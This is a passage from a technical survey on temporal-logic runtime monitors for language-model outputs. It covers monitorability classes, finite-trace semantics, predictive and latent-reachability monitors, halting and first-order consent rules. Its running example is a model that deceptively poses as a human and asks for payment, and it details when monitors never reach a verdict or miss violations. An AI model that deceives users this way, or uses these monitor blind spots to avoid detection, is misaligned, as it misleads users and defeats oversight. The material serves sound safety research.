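By Roşu's theorem, a safety property requires some condition on the trace so far to hold at every step. This condition can always be that the trace so far is not a bad prefix. If LTL can express the property, past-time LTL can express this condition as a formula α, and the property is equivalent to G α. Havelund and Peled credit this correspondence to Manna and Pnueli. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) uses a related form, in which every non-empty prefix must satisfy a formula about finite traces.

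A and B already have the form G α, and E has an equivalent past-time version. This form is the easiest to check while a model generates text, because past-time recursion can evaluate α at each token with little memory.

A carelessly chosen α can delay the alarm. Suppose one team requires an admission on the step right after a pose, and another forbids one there. The combined rule is G(Y h → (c ∧ ¬c)). After a pose at step 2, no continuation can satisfy this rule, so the LTL3 verdict is already false. But a past-time monitor that checks "Y h → (c ∧ ¬c)" at each step first fails at step 3. An α that means "not a bad prefix" would be false at step 2, so the monitor would raise the alarm then.

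A future-time formula is a safety property if it contains no "until" and no "eventually" once every negation has been pushed inwards to the atomic propositions. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (2021) calls this fragment Safety-LTL and reports that it can express every LTL safety property. The future-time version of B becomes G(¬h ∨ G ¬p), which passes the test. D becomes G(¬h ∨ F c), which fails because F means "eventually".

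The test can also reject a safety property because of how it is written. For example, F c ∧ G ¬c contains "eventually", but no trace satisfies it, so every prefix is bad and the formula is a safety property. The LTL toolkit Spot has a command that tests whether a formula is a safety property, whatever operators it contains. Its documentation uses "monitorable" to mean "safety", which is much narrower than the standard definition. This narrower meaning fits how people use monitors, since *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* describes a focus on safety properties as common practice.

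### How little "monitorable" promises

Under the rule A ∧ D, the model must never pose as a human and ask for payment in the same step, and an admission must come with or after every pose. Any prefix can be followed by {h, p}, which violates A, so the rule is monitorable. Yet the monitor never gives a verdict on D. If a model poses as a human at step 1, never admits it and never asks for payment, the verdict stays inconclusive forever.

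Amjad and colleagues define the *safety closure* of a property as the set of all infinite traces with no finite prefix that refutes the property. A monitor can report a violation only if the trace lies outside the closure. For D, the closure contains all traces. For A ∧ D, the closure is A, because any prefix that has not violated A can be continued with {c} forever to satisfy both A and D. A monitor for A ∧ D therefore raises an alarm at the same moments as a monitor for A alone. A developer who took "monitorable" to mean that the monitor will check the property would wrongly think that D was covered.

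*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) describes monitorability as a spectrum, on which more properties qualify as less is required of the monitor. One of its examples, "failure never occurs and success is eventually reached", has the same weakness as A ∧ D. It is monitorable under the definition credited to Pnueli and Zaks, but not under three others, which admit only safety properties.

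A property is monitorable if the occurrence of some sequence of labels always settles it, no matter what else the property requires. Diekert and colleagues give the extreme example of a property of text in 7-bit ASCII code, which has 33 non-printable characters. A monitor could wait for one of these characters to appear as an encoding error, which would meet the definition but give its users almost no information.

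The set {h, p} has the same role in A ∧ D as the non-printable character. If the developer replaced the three detectors with one classifier that assigns at most one concept to each token, {h, p} could never occur. A would then always hold, and A ∧ D would be equivalent to D, so the rule would no longer be monitorable even though its formula had not changed.

It seems better to keep A and D as separate rules, so that the developer learns that one has a working monitor and the other needs a deadline.

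### Finer classes

Amjad and colleagues arrange several notions of monitorability in a hierarchy, again with computer-checked proofs. Each example in the table below belongs to the class in its row but to none of the classes above it.

| Class | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong monitorable | Every infinite trace has a definitive prefix | c ∨ X c ∨ X X c |
| Safety | Every violating trace has a bad prefix | A, B, E |
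| Guarantee | Every satisfying trace has a good prefix | C |
| Obligation | A Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties | F h → F c |
| Monitorable in the standard sense | No prefix is ugly | A ∧ D |
| Weak monitorable | At least one prefix is definitive | X c ∨ G F c |
| Not even weak monitorable | No prefix is definitive | D, G F c |

The strong monitorable properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. The example in the table requires an admission within the first three steps, so every trace gets a verdict by step 3. Neither the safety class nor the guarantee class contains the other, and both lie within the obligation properties. A ∧ D is not an obligation property. If it were, it would still be one when {h, p} cannot occur, but in that case it is equivalent to D, which is not an obligation property.

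The hierarchy also has a geometric description, in which the distance between two traces halves with each additional step they share before diverging. The traces on which a monitor never reaches a verdict form the boundary of the property, since satisfying and violating traces both lie arbitrarily close to them. A strongly monitorable property has no boundary. A property is monitorable in the standard sense if every prefix has at least one continuation off the boundary. Every trace is on the boundary of D. The boundary of A consists of all the traces that satisfy it, so a monitor never gives a well-behaved model the verdict "true".

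Combining weakly monitorable rules can produce a rule that is not weakly monitorable. An example adapted from Amjad and colleagues uses the rules G F c ∨ X h and G F c ∨ X ¬h. The first is true if the set at step 2 contains h, and the second is true if it does not. No trace satisfies both X h and X ¬h, so the conjunction of the two rules is equivalent to G F c, which no prefix settles.

A monitor for a weak monitorable rule can still be useful for part of a run. Ferrando and Cardoso argue for building such monitors in *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021). Havelund and Peled give an algorithm that tracks during the run whether a positive or negative verdict is still possible, so the monitor can stop when neither is. For X c ∨ G F c on the example trace, the monitor could stop after step 2.

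A developer also needs to know which verdicts to expect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, divide the monitorable properties into three classes and put everything else in a fourth:

- Positively monitorable: a monitor can report satisfaction but never violation. C is an example.
- Negatively monitorable: a monitor can report violation but never satisfaction. A, B and E are examples.
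- Neutrally monitorable: at the start, both verdicts are possible.
- Non-monitorable: some prefix is ugly. D is an example.

The formula ¬p U c is neutrally monitorable. It requires the model to state at some point that it is an AI and not to request payment before then. The formula becomes true if the first set is {c} and false if it is {p}. In the example trace, the payment request makes it false at step 5. The formula is also a guarantee property, which shows that such properties can have both good and bad prefixes.

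Developers can use this classification to decide which responses to program. A monitor will never report that A holds, so they don't need to write code for that case. The classification can also reveal mistakes, such as Chen and colleagues' example of a developer who puts an unwanted "always" in front of a formula. Here, that corresponds to writing G(h → (¬p U c)) instead of h → (¬p U c). Both formulas are monitorable, but only the version without "always" can become true. However, four-valued monitorability does not expose the problem with A ∧ D, which is negatively monitorable just like A.

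Chen and colleagues used their classification tool, Monic, on 97 LTL formulas from the specification patterns of Dwyer and colleagues. Monic classified 55 as monitorable (6 positively, 40 negatively and 9 neutrally) and 42 as non-monitorable. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart had earlier inspected the monitors by hand, and their count differed on one formula. Chen and colleagues inspected it themselves and confirmed Monic's answer. A standard template therefore doesn't guarantee a useful monitor, since more than two in five of these formulas have a prefix after which no verdict is possible.

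### The cost of classifying a formula

One way to test whether a formula is monitorable is to build its monitor automaton and look for a reachable state from which the monitor can never reach "true" or "false". The automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, so researchers have asked whether a faster method exists.

Bauer claimed that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, for properties given either as LTL formulas or as Büchi automata. Diekert and colleagues confirm this for Büchi automata. For LTL formulas, they prove only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and that exponential memory (EXPSPACE) is enough. The bound for automata does not carry over to formulas because a formula can be exponentially shorter than its automaton. They also prove that testing an LTL formula for *liveness*, the property that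 no finite prefix is bad, is EXPSPACE-complete, whereas Bauer had given PSPACE.

Havelund and Peled state that deciding monitorability for LTL is EXPSPACE-complete, which would contradict Bauer's claim. But their hardness proof wrongly assumes that if a prefix is good for F φ, then some suffix of that prefix is good for φ. A counterexample is φ = G F c ∨ G ¬c. Every trace satisfies F φ, because c either occurs infinitely often or eventually stops occurring, so even the empty prefix is good for F φ. But no prefix is good for φ, because any prefix can be followed by one more c and then none, which violates φ. EXPSPACE-completeness may still be correct, but it needs a different proof. The results of Diekert and colleagues place the complexity somewhere between PSPACE and EXPSPACE.

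This uncertainty probably matters little for safety rules, because the formulas are short and a developer classifies them only once, before deployment. Chen and colleagues also ran Monic on a laptop with only 4 GB of memory.

### Why the verdicts of the parts are not enough

An LTL3 monitor can't evaluate each part of a formula separately and combine the verdicts with a truth table, because a disjunction of two inconclusive parts is sometimes true and sometimes inconclusive. Before the first step, F c and F ¬c are both inconclusive, but F c ∨ F ¬c is true, because the first set either contains c or doesn't. F c and F ¬h are also both inconclusive at that point, but F c ∨ F ¬h is inconclusive too, because the model could pose (h) at every step and never admit it (c).

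Amjad and colleagues show that LTL3 can be defined by building up from the parts of a formula, which Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart had concluded was impossible. The definition works if each part carries more information than its current verdict. Amjad and colleagues assign to each formula the set of all prefixes that settle it as true and the set of all prefixes that settle it as false. To obtain the "true" set for φ ∨ ψ, they take the union of the two "true" sets, then add every prefix whose continuations all lead into that union. For F c ∨ F ¬c, the union contains every non-empty prefix, and the second step adds the empty one.

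Software can still safely combine definite verdicts on the parts, as the faster evaluation by Bartocci and colleagues does.

### Assumptions about what can happen

LTL3 covers every continuation, including ones that the labelling function could never produce. If a developer can rule some of these out, a monitor needs to check only the rest, and some inconclusive verdicts become definite. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) lets the user declare such assumptions alongside the property. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) uses assumptions to monitor rules with real-time deadlines, and its experiments show that they can produce earlier verdicts.

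The simplest assumptions rule out combinations of labels. Suppose a developer derives two propositions from the same payment score, with p₁ true when the score is at least 0.5 and p₂ true when it is at least 0.8. Then p₂ cannot be true at a step where p₁ is false. G(p₂ → p₁) is inconclusive under plain LTL3, but with this assumption it is true before the model writes anything. Similarly, A is true from the start if one classifier assigns at most one concept to each token.

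Assumptions about later steps can even decide D. If, soon after the pose detector fires, the serving software always inserts a notice that the user is talking to an AI, and the AI detector always recognises the notice, D is true from the start. If instead an output filter removes every such statement, so that c never occurs, D becomes false at the first pose, step 2 of the example.

Assumptions can also help when a detector's output is missing. Kallwies and colleagues treat an unobserved value as an unknown in a formula and solve for it as more of the run arrives. Suppose the pose detector failed at steps 2 and 3 of the example but worked at every other step. At step 5 the monitor could not determine whether the payment request came after a pose, so B would be inconclusive. Now assume the model says it is an AI only after it has posed as a human. The admission at step 7 then implies an earlier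 pose, which must have been at step 2 or 3 because the detector found none at the other steps. The monitor can therefore report at step 7 that B is false.

These verdicts are reliable only if the monitor's assumptions hold for the detectors' labels, not just for the underlying concepts. Even if nobody can pose as a human and admit to being an AI in the same word, two independently trained detectors could still both fire on that word. If the trace breaks an assumption, no permitted continuation is left, and the conditions for "true" and "false" both hold trivially. A monitor therefore needs a separate way to report that an assumption has failed.

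### The verdicts each kind of rule can receive

The table covers common wishes about what a model's detectors should show, with no assumptions about which labels can occur.

| Wish | Formula | Can become true | Can become false | Can stay inconclusive forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never a pose and a payment request at once | G ¬(h ∧ p) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never a payment request once there has been a pose | G(h → G ¬p) | No | Yes | Yes |
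| An admission within three steps of every pose | G(h → (c ∨ X c ∨ X X c ∨ X X X c)) | No | Yes | Yes |
| An admission within the first three steps | c ∨ X c ∨ X X c | Yes | Yes | No |
| An admission, and no payment request before it | ¬p U c | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eventually an admission | F c | Yes | No | Yes |
| An admission at some point if there is ever a pose | F h → F c | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always eventually an admission after a pose | G(h → F c) | No | No | Always does |
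| Admissions infinitely often | G F c | No | No | Always does |
| Eventually no more poses | F G ¬h | No | No | Always does |

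## What changes when the output ends or its continuation can be predicted

LTL3 can never settle D, G(h → F c), because any prefix might continue with endless admissions or with endless poses. But a real reply ends, often after a few hundred tokens, and a monitor can then give D a final verdict. At every point before the end, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the monitor can use these probabilities to give an early warning, which is useful but can be wrong.

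### Formulas on traces that end

*LTLf* has the same syntax as LTL but applies to traces with a last step, n. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, keep the rules for atomic propositions and Boolean operators and limit the temporal operators to the steps that exist:

| Formula | Holds at step i when |
| --- | --- |
| X φ | i < n, and φ holds at step i + 1 |
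| F φ | φ holds at some step from i to n |
| G φ | φ holds at every step from i to n |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step k from i to n, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k |

If the example trace {}, {h}, {h}, {}, {p}, {}, {c}, {} stops at step 8, D is true because both poses come before the admission at step 7 and no more can follow. If the trace had stopped at step 6, D would be false. The verdict on A also becomes true at step 8, which can never happen on an endless trace.

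Some formulas mean something different on a finite trace. G F c requires infinitely many admissions on an endless trace. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace, G F c and F G c both require only that c hold at the last step. D keeps a sensible meaning because the implication separates its G from its F.

The truth of formulas with "next" can also depend on where the output ends. Suppose a reply ends one step after a pose, with no admission. E is then false even though the three-step deadline hasn't passed, because X c requires a next step. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) includes a *weak next* operator, which is true at the last step regardless of the formula it applies to. Replacing every X in E with weak next lets a reply end before the deadline without breaking the rule. But it also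 lets the model pose as a human in its last sentence and never correct itself, so neither version is right for every purpose.

With a token limit, every LTLf formula has a final verdict by the limit, because the software ends the reply there if the model hasn't already ended it. The final verdict on D may not come until then, because as long as one more step is possible, the reply could end with {c}, which satisfies D, or with {h}, which violates it. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model might ask for payment at token 200 and the user might pay before the final verdict arrives at token 4,000. The limit can also make D false by cutting off a reply just before the admission, so a monitor should record whether the model or the software ended the reply.

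### Four verdicts before the end

While a reply is still running, a monitor can report what the verdict would be if the reply ended now, and whether that could change. This gives four verdicts on a prefix u:

- true, if φ holds on u and on every continuation of u
- presumably true, if φ holds on u but fails on some continuation
- presumably false, if φ fails on u but holds on some continuation
- false, if φ fails on u and on every continuation

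De Giacomo and colleagues use these definitions, with finite continuations, to monitor business processes, which are expected to reach an end. They call the two middle verdicts temporary. The older version for endless traces, RV-LTL, starts from the LTL3 verdict and uses the finite-trace value only to split "inconclusive" in two. Both versions give the same results on the example:

| Formula | Step 1 | Steps 2–4 | Steps 5–6 | Steps 7–8 |
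| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true |
| B | presumably true | presumably true | false | false |
| C | presumably false | presumably false | presumably false | true |
| D | presumably true | presumably false | presumably false | presumably true |
| E | presumably true | presumably false | false | false |
| E with weak next | presumably true | presumably true | false | false |

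The monitor for D now has two useful states, "no pose pending" and "pose pending", which the LTL3 construction merged because both were inconclusive. De Giacomo and colleagues build a single finite automaton and give each state one of four colours, based on whether a trace ending there satisfies the formula and whether a later state could reverse that answer. Their framework also allows one rule to depend on another rule's verdict. For instance, once B is permanently false, a second rule could require the model to tell the user not to pay.

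Amjad and colleagues object to treating a prefix as if it were a completed trace. While a system is running, only the observation is finite, and a presumptive verdict applies only if execution stops there. They describe a light that alternates between on and off, and a rule that it must be on infinitely often. The light seems to obey the rule, yet the verdict flips at every step because it depends only on the last observed state. In the example, the verdict on G F c likewise changes from presumably true at step 7 to presumably false at step 8, although nothing has gone wrong in between.

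They also state that the only presumptive verdict a safety property can receive is "presumably true". That holds for A and B, but it can fail for formulas with "next". E is a safety property, and it is presumably false from step 2 to step 4 unless the developer uses weak next.

Bartocci and colleagues base the presumption on the trace's history. In one of their examples, requests arrive at steps 1, 4 and 7, grants arrive at steps 3 and 6, and observation stops at step 7. The rule that every request is eventually granted would be presumably false under the four-valued semantics, since the last request is still open. But both earlier grants took two steps, so their method presumes that the third will also come. In a second trace, the request at step 4 has waited three steps without a grant, longer than the earlier wait, so the method presumes a violation. This method seems better suited to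 finding bugs than to enforcing safety rules, because a model that has taken a long time to correct earlier poses would get more time to correct the next one.

### Replies, conversations and long-running agents

How much the ending helps depends on what the developer treats as one trace. Suppose that steps 1 to 4 of the example are one reply and steps 5 to 8 are the next. Under LTLf, the completed traces receive these verdicts:

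| Formula | First reply alone | Second reply alone | Both replies as one trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | true | true | false |
| D | false | true | true |

A monitor that restarts with each reply misses the violation of B, because the pose and the payment request are in different replies. The monitor therefore has to keep the stored bit for O h between replies. For D, restarting may be better, because the user can act on the first reply before the second arrives, so an admission in the second reply may come too late.

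A single reply ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches the length limit, but a conversation has no clear end because the user may return a month later. The software could declare a conversation over after a day of silence, but D's final verdict would then come too late for anyone to use. Until then, "presumably false" is still worth showing to a human reviewer, because it means that a pose has not yet been followed by an admission.

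The objection of Amjad and colleagues applies most strongly to an agent that runs for months, because its trace is closest to the endless traces of standard LTL. A developer can divide the agent's work into tasks with definite ends and check each task under LTLf. For rules that span tasks, a deadline is more reliable than a presumptive verdict.

### Deadlines

Replacing D with E turns the requirement for an admission into a safety property, because no continuation can undo a missed deadline. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* makes the same change for access to a shared resource, where the requirement that nobody waits forever becomes a safety property once it sets a fixed maximum wait.

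However, E forbids some traces that D allows. In the example, the admission comes five steps after the first pose, but E raises an alarm at step 5, two steps before the admission. This is a false alarm with respect to D, and it would occur even if every detector were perfect. A five-step deadline would avoid it, but would also delay the alarm by two steps for a model that never admits anything.

One way to choose a deadline is to collect conversations that reviewers consider acceptable and measure the longest wait in each. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, calibrate a score threshold with a statistical method that would also work here. Let R(k) be the share of n acceptable conversations in which some wait exceeds k steps. The developer picks the smallest k for which

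(n · R(k) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the tolerated false-alarm rate. With 200 conversations and ε = 5%, at most nine may exceed the deadline. The false-alarm rate on new acceptable conversations is then at most 5% on average over possible calibration sets, provided that the new conversations come from the same distribution. A new model that writes longer sentences could break that condition.

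This calibration controls only false alarms. It may produce a deadline of 300 tokens when a user needs the correction within 50. No deadline would then satisfy both the limit on false alarms and the user's need, so it would be better to change the model's behaviour or the rule.

### The probability of a violation

LTL3 gives equal standing to a continuation that the model would almost certainly produce and one that it would produce once in a billion replies. A predictive monitor weighs them. For a prefix u that is not yet bad, it estimates

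Pₖ(u) = the probability that the trace becomes a bad prefix within the next k steps.

For B, after a pose, this is the probability that the model asks for payment within k steps. For D, it is always zero on an endless trace because D has no bad prefixes, so a developer can instead estimate the probability that the reply ends within k steps while a pose is pending.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes that language models could supply likely continuations to monitors of other systems, such as self-driving cars. When the monitored system is itself a language model, that same model is the obvious source of continuations. The software copies the current state of the conversation and the monitor, samples perhaps 100 continuations of 50 tokens each, runs the detectors on them, and counts how many break the rule. If 20 do, the estimated probability of a violation is 20%, with a standard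 error of four percentage points. If none do, the true probability could still be about 3%.

A single estimate made this way takes up to 5,000 extra tokens, so a monitor could hardly make one after every token, but it could make one at selected points, such as when the bit for O h turns on. TRAC, the progression-based system for agents, also makes predictions, and tests of it come later with the experiments on text.

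### Latent reachability

A trained network can replace most of this sampling by estimating the outcome from the current activation. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) adapt a control theory technique for finding the states from which a system, such as an autonomous car, will end up in a failure state. They treat the activation zₜ of the latest token at layer 20 as the state and offensive text as the failure.

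They first need a score for the text produced so far. An existing classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, gives the probability that the text is offensive, and ℓ(zₜ) is 0.5 minus that probability. A score of zero or less therefore counts as failure. The *value function* is the lowest score that the rest of the reply will reach:

V(zₜ) = min { ℓ(zₜ), ℓ(zₜ₊₁), …, ℓ(z_T) }

where T is the last step. If V(zₜ) is zero or less, the text is offensive now or will become so. During generation the later scores are unknown, so a network with one very wide hidden layer learns to predict V from zₜ alone. Its training data consist of replies by the same language model to prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Training works backwards through each reply, using the fact that V(zₜ) is the smaller of ℓ(zₜ) and V(zₜ₊₁). A simpler variant labels every token with the score of the complete reply.

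Karnik and Bansal tested five models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. For Llama 2 7B, the main version flagged 98.5% of the unsafe replies and 25% of the safe ones. The simpler version flagged 96% of the unsafe replies and 16% of the safe ones. They also tested two earlier methods for comparison, one of which flagged almost every reply and the other almost none. Across the five models, the main version's first correct alarm came on average between the 7th and the 12th token. Karnik and Bansal put the warning time at 7 to 10 tokens, which is enough for software to stop the reply but far too short for a person to step in.

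Flagging a quarter of safe replies would make roughly 60% of the alarms false, because only about 14% of Llama 2's replies to the BeaverTails test prompts were unsafe. The correct answers came from the same tweet classifier that provided the training scores, so the results measure how well the network predicts that classifier's scores, which may differ from human judgements of harm.

The method also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token, so each prompt has only one continuation. With ordinary sampling, the same activation can lead to both safe and unsafe replies, so a single value can't describe them all. One token's activation omits much of what the model has stored about earlier text.

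The target here is the temporal formula G ¬o, where o means that the text so far is offensive. Predicting violations of B would also require the stored bit for O h, because an upcoming payment request violates B if it follows a pose and is acceptable otherwise.

### Model checking a limited set of continuations

Software can list the most likely continuations and compute their probabilities exactly, instead of sampling them. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool called LLMChecker that does this. PCTL, or probabilistic computation tree logic, can express statements such as "the probability of eventually reaching a biased text is below 1%".

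The tool starts from a given text. At each step it keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α, or until it has kept k of them. It then extends every resulting text in the same way, up to a fixed length L. The discarded tokens at a step share one terminal state, which holds their combined probability. The result is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A standard model checker then computes the probability of reaching any chosen kind of state.

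A user-supplied function turns each text into a number, such as its count of gendered words. For B, that function could run the detectors and the past-time monitor over the text and return 1 if the rule is broken. The probability of "eventually 1" would then be the probability of a violation within L tokens.

Because of the terminal states, the reported violation probability is only a lower bound. Gross and colleagues give α = 0.9 and k = 3 as an example setting for Google's Gemma model. Even if the kept tokens cover 90% of the probability at every step, ten steps can leave only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, inside the analysis. The other 65% is in terminal states whose texts nobody has examined. If the tool reports a violation probability of 2%, the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 67%, and a reported zero means only that no kept continuation breaks the rule.

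Raising α and k narrows the gap but makes the chain larger. With three tokens per step, the chain can contain up to 59,049 texts of ten tokens, or about 3.5 billion texts of twenty. The approach seems practical for checking a few critical prompts before deployment, but much less so for monitoring every reply. Ferrando points to Pro2Guard, which avoids this growth by modelling an agent's behaviour as a more abstract Markov chain, though its predictions depend on how well the abstraction fits.

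### What a predicted verdict loses

When an LTL3 monitor reports that B is false, every continuation breaks B, and the verdict will never change. A predicted violation may not happen, and the prediction can change. For example, the model may have a 90% chance of asking for payment at one token and a 5% chance two tokens later, after starting the sentence with "I can't". Stopping the output at the first token prevents anyone from learning whether the violation would have happened. The estimate also depends on the sampling settings and the predictor's training data, whereas the definitive verdict depends only on the formula and the labels.

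Calibration restores part of the guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues' method raises an alarm as soon as the output's safety score falls below a threshold chosen to keep the false-alarm rate under a set level. The rate stayed under that level in their tests of this method, but the share of unsafe outputs caught depended on how the score was computed. A classifier trained to recognise harm token by token caught nearly all of them on one dataset. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, caught less than 80% on red-team conversations. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a dedicated step checker caught over 90% of incorrect mathematical solutions, while a score based on the model's own token probabilities caught around half.

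Ferrando suggests that a monitor should discard unreliable predictions and fall back on the classical verdict. It seems sensible to go further and reserve irreversible actions for definitive verdicts when the harm allows time to wait for one. The software could hold back tokens or run a slower check when the predicted risk is high, and end the reply only after an actual bad prefix. If a single token can complete the harm, a definitive verdict would come too late to prevent it.

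### What halting can enforce

Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of one run and can only stop the system when it is about to break the policy. He showed that they must all be safety properties, in three steps:

1. The monitor sees a single run, so the policy has to judge each run by itself, without comparing it to others.
2. The run may end at any moment. The monitor can't let an unacceptable prefix continue in the hope that later steps will repair it, so every prefix of an acceptable run must be acceptable too.
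3. If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

Schneider's example, a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file, has the same form as B. When the model is about to ask for payment after a pose, the software can stop the reply if it releases each token only after the monitor has read it.

D fails the second condition. The prefix {}, {h} violates D if the reply ends there, although the complete example satisfies it. To guarantee D by halting alone, the monitor would have to block every pose that doesn't come with an admission in the same step, which means enforcing G(h → c), a safety property that implies D. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces the weaker one, but also forbids harmless runs and, in the extreme case, forbids everything. E with weak next is a less strict substitute, but a monitor that halts the reply at the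 deadline still leaves the user without an admission.

Halting the model can cause a violation. If the software stops the example at step 5 to enforce B, the model never makes the admission at step 7, and D is false on the completed trace. A system with both rules therefore needs to do something after it stops the model, such as displaying its own notice that the user was talking to an AI.

That notice can be used to get around the theorem. The second step of the argument assumes that a run can end before anything repairs it, but the software serving a language model usually controls the ending. Whenever the model tries to end a reply while a pose is pending, the software can add the notice first. D then holds on every completed reply, as long as the c detector recognises the notice. C could be enforced in the same way.

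Halting the model can't enforce every safety property, either. A rule that the user must never type a card number is a safety property, but halting the model can't prevent the user from typing one.

Steering is another alternative to halting. When the predicted value drops below a threshold, Karnik and Bansal's system tries small random changes to the activation and keeps the one with the highest value. On prompts that had led to unsafe replies, the main version made 54% to 85% of replies safe, depending on the model. The replies usually became less similar to the prompts. In one case, a question about being in someone's shoes turned into one about being in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm". Because some steered replies will still break a rule like B, steering can't replace a halting monitor for it, but it could reduce how often the monitor has to stop a reply.

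## Formulas that quantify over people, objects and data

The formulas so far treat "the model asks for payment" as one proposition, whoever the model asks. That is enough for a chat with a single user. Suppose a model in a group chat is collecting money for a shared holiday, and it must never ask a person for payment unless that person has consented. With p for "the model asks for payment" and a for "somebody consents", the closest propositional formula is G(p → O a), but one person's consent would satisfy it for the whole group.

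*First-order* temporal logic replaces propositions with *predicates*, which take arguments, and adds the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). The rule becomes

∀x: G(asks(x) → O consents(x))

Each step of the trace is now a set of facts about particular people:

| Step | Facts | Consented so far | Violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | nobody | none |
| 2 | consents(Ana) | Ana | none |
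| 3 | asks(Ana) | Ana | none |
| 4 | asks(Ben) | Ana | Ben |
| 5 | consents(Ben) | Ana, Ben | none |

The propositional formula holds at step 4 because Ana consented at step 2. The first-order formula is false from step 4 on, and Ben's consent at step 5 is too late to change that.

If Ana and Ben are the only people who can join the chat, a developer can write one propositional formula for each and store one bit per formula. This doesn't work when the names are unknown in advance.

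### What the monitor has to remember

Past-time recursion still works, with a set in place of a bit. Let Sₜ be the set of people who have consented by step t:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ {x : consents(x) at step t}

The monitor raises an alarm for every x such that asks(x) holds at step t and x is not in Sₜ. The set grows with every new person who consents, and no monitor for this rule can avoid needing more memory as the number of people grows. Among n people there are 2ⁿ possible sets of consenters. Any two of these sets differ in at least one person, and a payment request to that person would break the rule in one case but not the other. The monitor therefore needs a different state for each set, which takes at least n bits. No fixed amount of memory is enough if the number of people is unlimited.

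The amount of data a monitor must store can grow faster for rules about pairs than for rules about single items. To check "never send x's data to y unless x has approved y" for a service with 1,000 users and 100 possible recipients, the monitor might have to store 100,000 pairs.

Letting consent expire is one way to limit the growth of a monitor's memory. *Metric first-order temporal logic*, or MFOTL, attaches time limits to the temporal operators, so that O[0,24] consents(x) means "x consented within the last 24 hours". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that allows a data export only if consent is at most 24 hours old. The test log has a consent at hour 0, exports at hours 12 and 48, a new consent at hour 50 and another export at hour 60. Only the export at hour 48 breaks the rule. A monitor for this rule can delete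 each consent after a day, so its memory use depends on how many people consent in one day, not on how long the system has run.

| Rule | What the monitor stores between steps |
| --- | --- |
| Any propositional LTL formula | A fixed amount |
| Ask only people who are in the customer database | Nothing |
| Ask only people who have consented, from a fixed list of n | n bits |
| Ask only people who have consented in the last 24 hours | Names and times from the last 24 hours |
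| Ask only people who have ever consented | Every name that has consented |

### How MonPoly and DejaVu evaluate a rule

MonPoly, an established monitor for MFOTL, treats a log as a series of tables. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020), which uses MonPoly as a baseline, translates each log event into rows of such tables. The user gives MonPoly the condition for a violation, which here is

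asks(x) ∧ ¬O consents(x)

At each step, the monitor takes the table of people the model has just asked and removes everyone in the table of past consents. The remaining rows are the violations, so the alarm at step 4 includes Ben's name.

This works because asks(x) provides a finite list to start from. Alone, ¬O consents(x) would be true of everyone in the world who has not consented, and no finite table could list them all. MonPoly handles the "safe-range" part of MFOTL, where a positive condition always limits the values a variable can take.

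DejaVu, which checks past-time first-order formulas, gives each new value a number and stores a set of values as a *binary decision diagram*, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions about the numbers' binary digits. Swapping the "yes" and "no" results at the end of the graph produces the complement of the set. DejaVu can therefore represent everyone who has not consented, including people who have not yet appeared.

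Rules with time limits are harder for this method. *Reelay* (2026) presents a monitor that uses the same technique as DejaVu for untimed rules but handles time differently. DejaVu timed out on the timed first-order benchmarks. Reelay also slowed down as the time limits grew, but much less.

Future operators usually need a deadline as well. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) reports that almost all monitoring procedures for metric logics have some restriction, such as allowing only bounded future operators or assuming that time comes in whole numbers. A rule that everyone who pays must receive a receipt within 24 hours satisfies the first restriction. If the rule only requires a receipt eventually, it violates that restriction, and no prefix can settle it, as with formula D.

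### What no monitor can decide

The consent monitor uses only the current and past steps. A monitor that gives verdicts in the style of LTL3 must also account for every possible continuation, which is impossible in general for first-order logic. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) proves this for a logic with future operators and quantifiers that range over the values occurring at the current step. Its introductory example is a rule that an Android app may send text messages only to numbers in the user's contacts.

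The *word problem* is to decide whether a given finite trace satisfies a formula. The separate *prefix problem* is to decide whether a given prefix is good or bad.

| | Propositional LTL | Their first-order logic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word problem | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Prefix problem | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |

"Undecidable" means no algorithm gives the right answer on every input. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which starts from a list of pairs of strings made of 0s and 1s. A solution is a sequence of these pairs, possibly with repeats, for which joining the first strings gives the same result as joining the second strings. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but no algorithm can determine for every list whether a solution exists.

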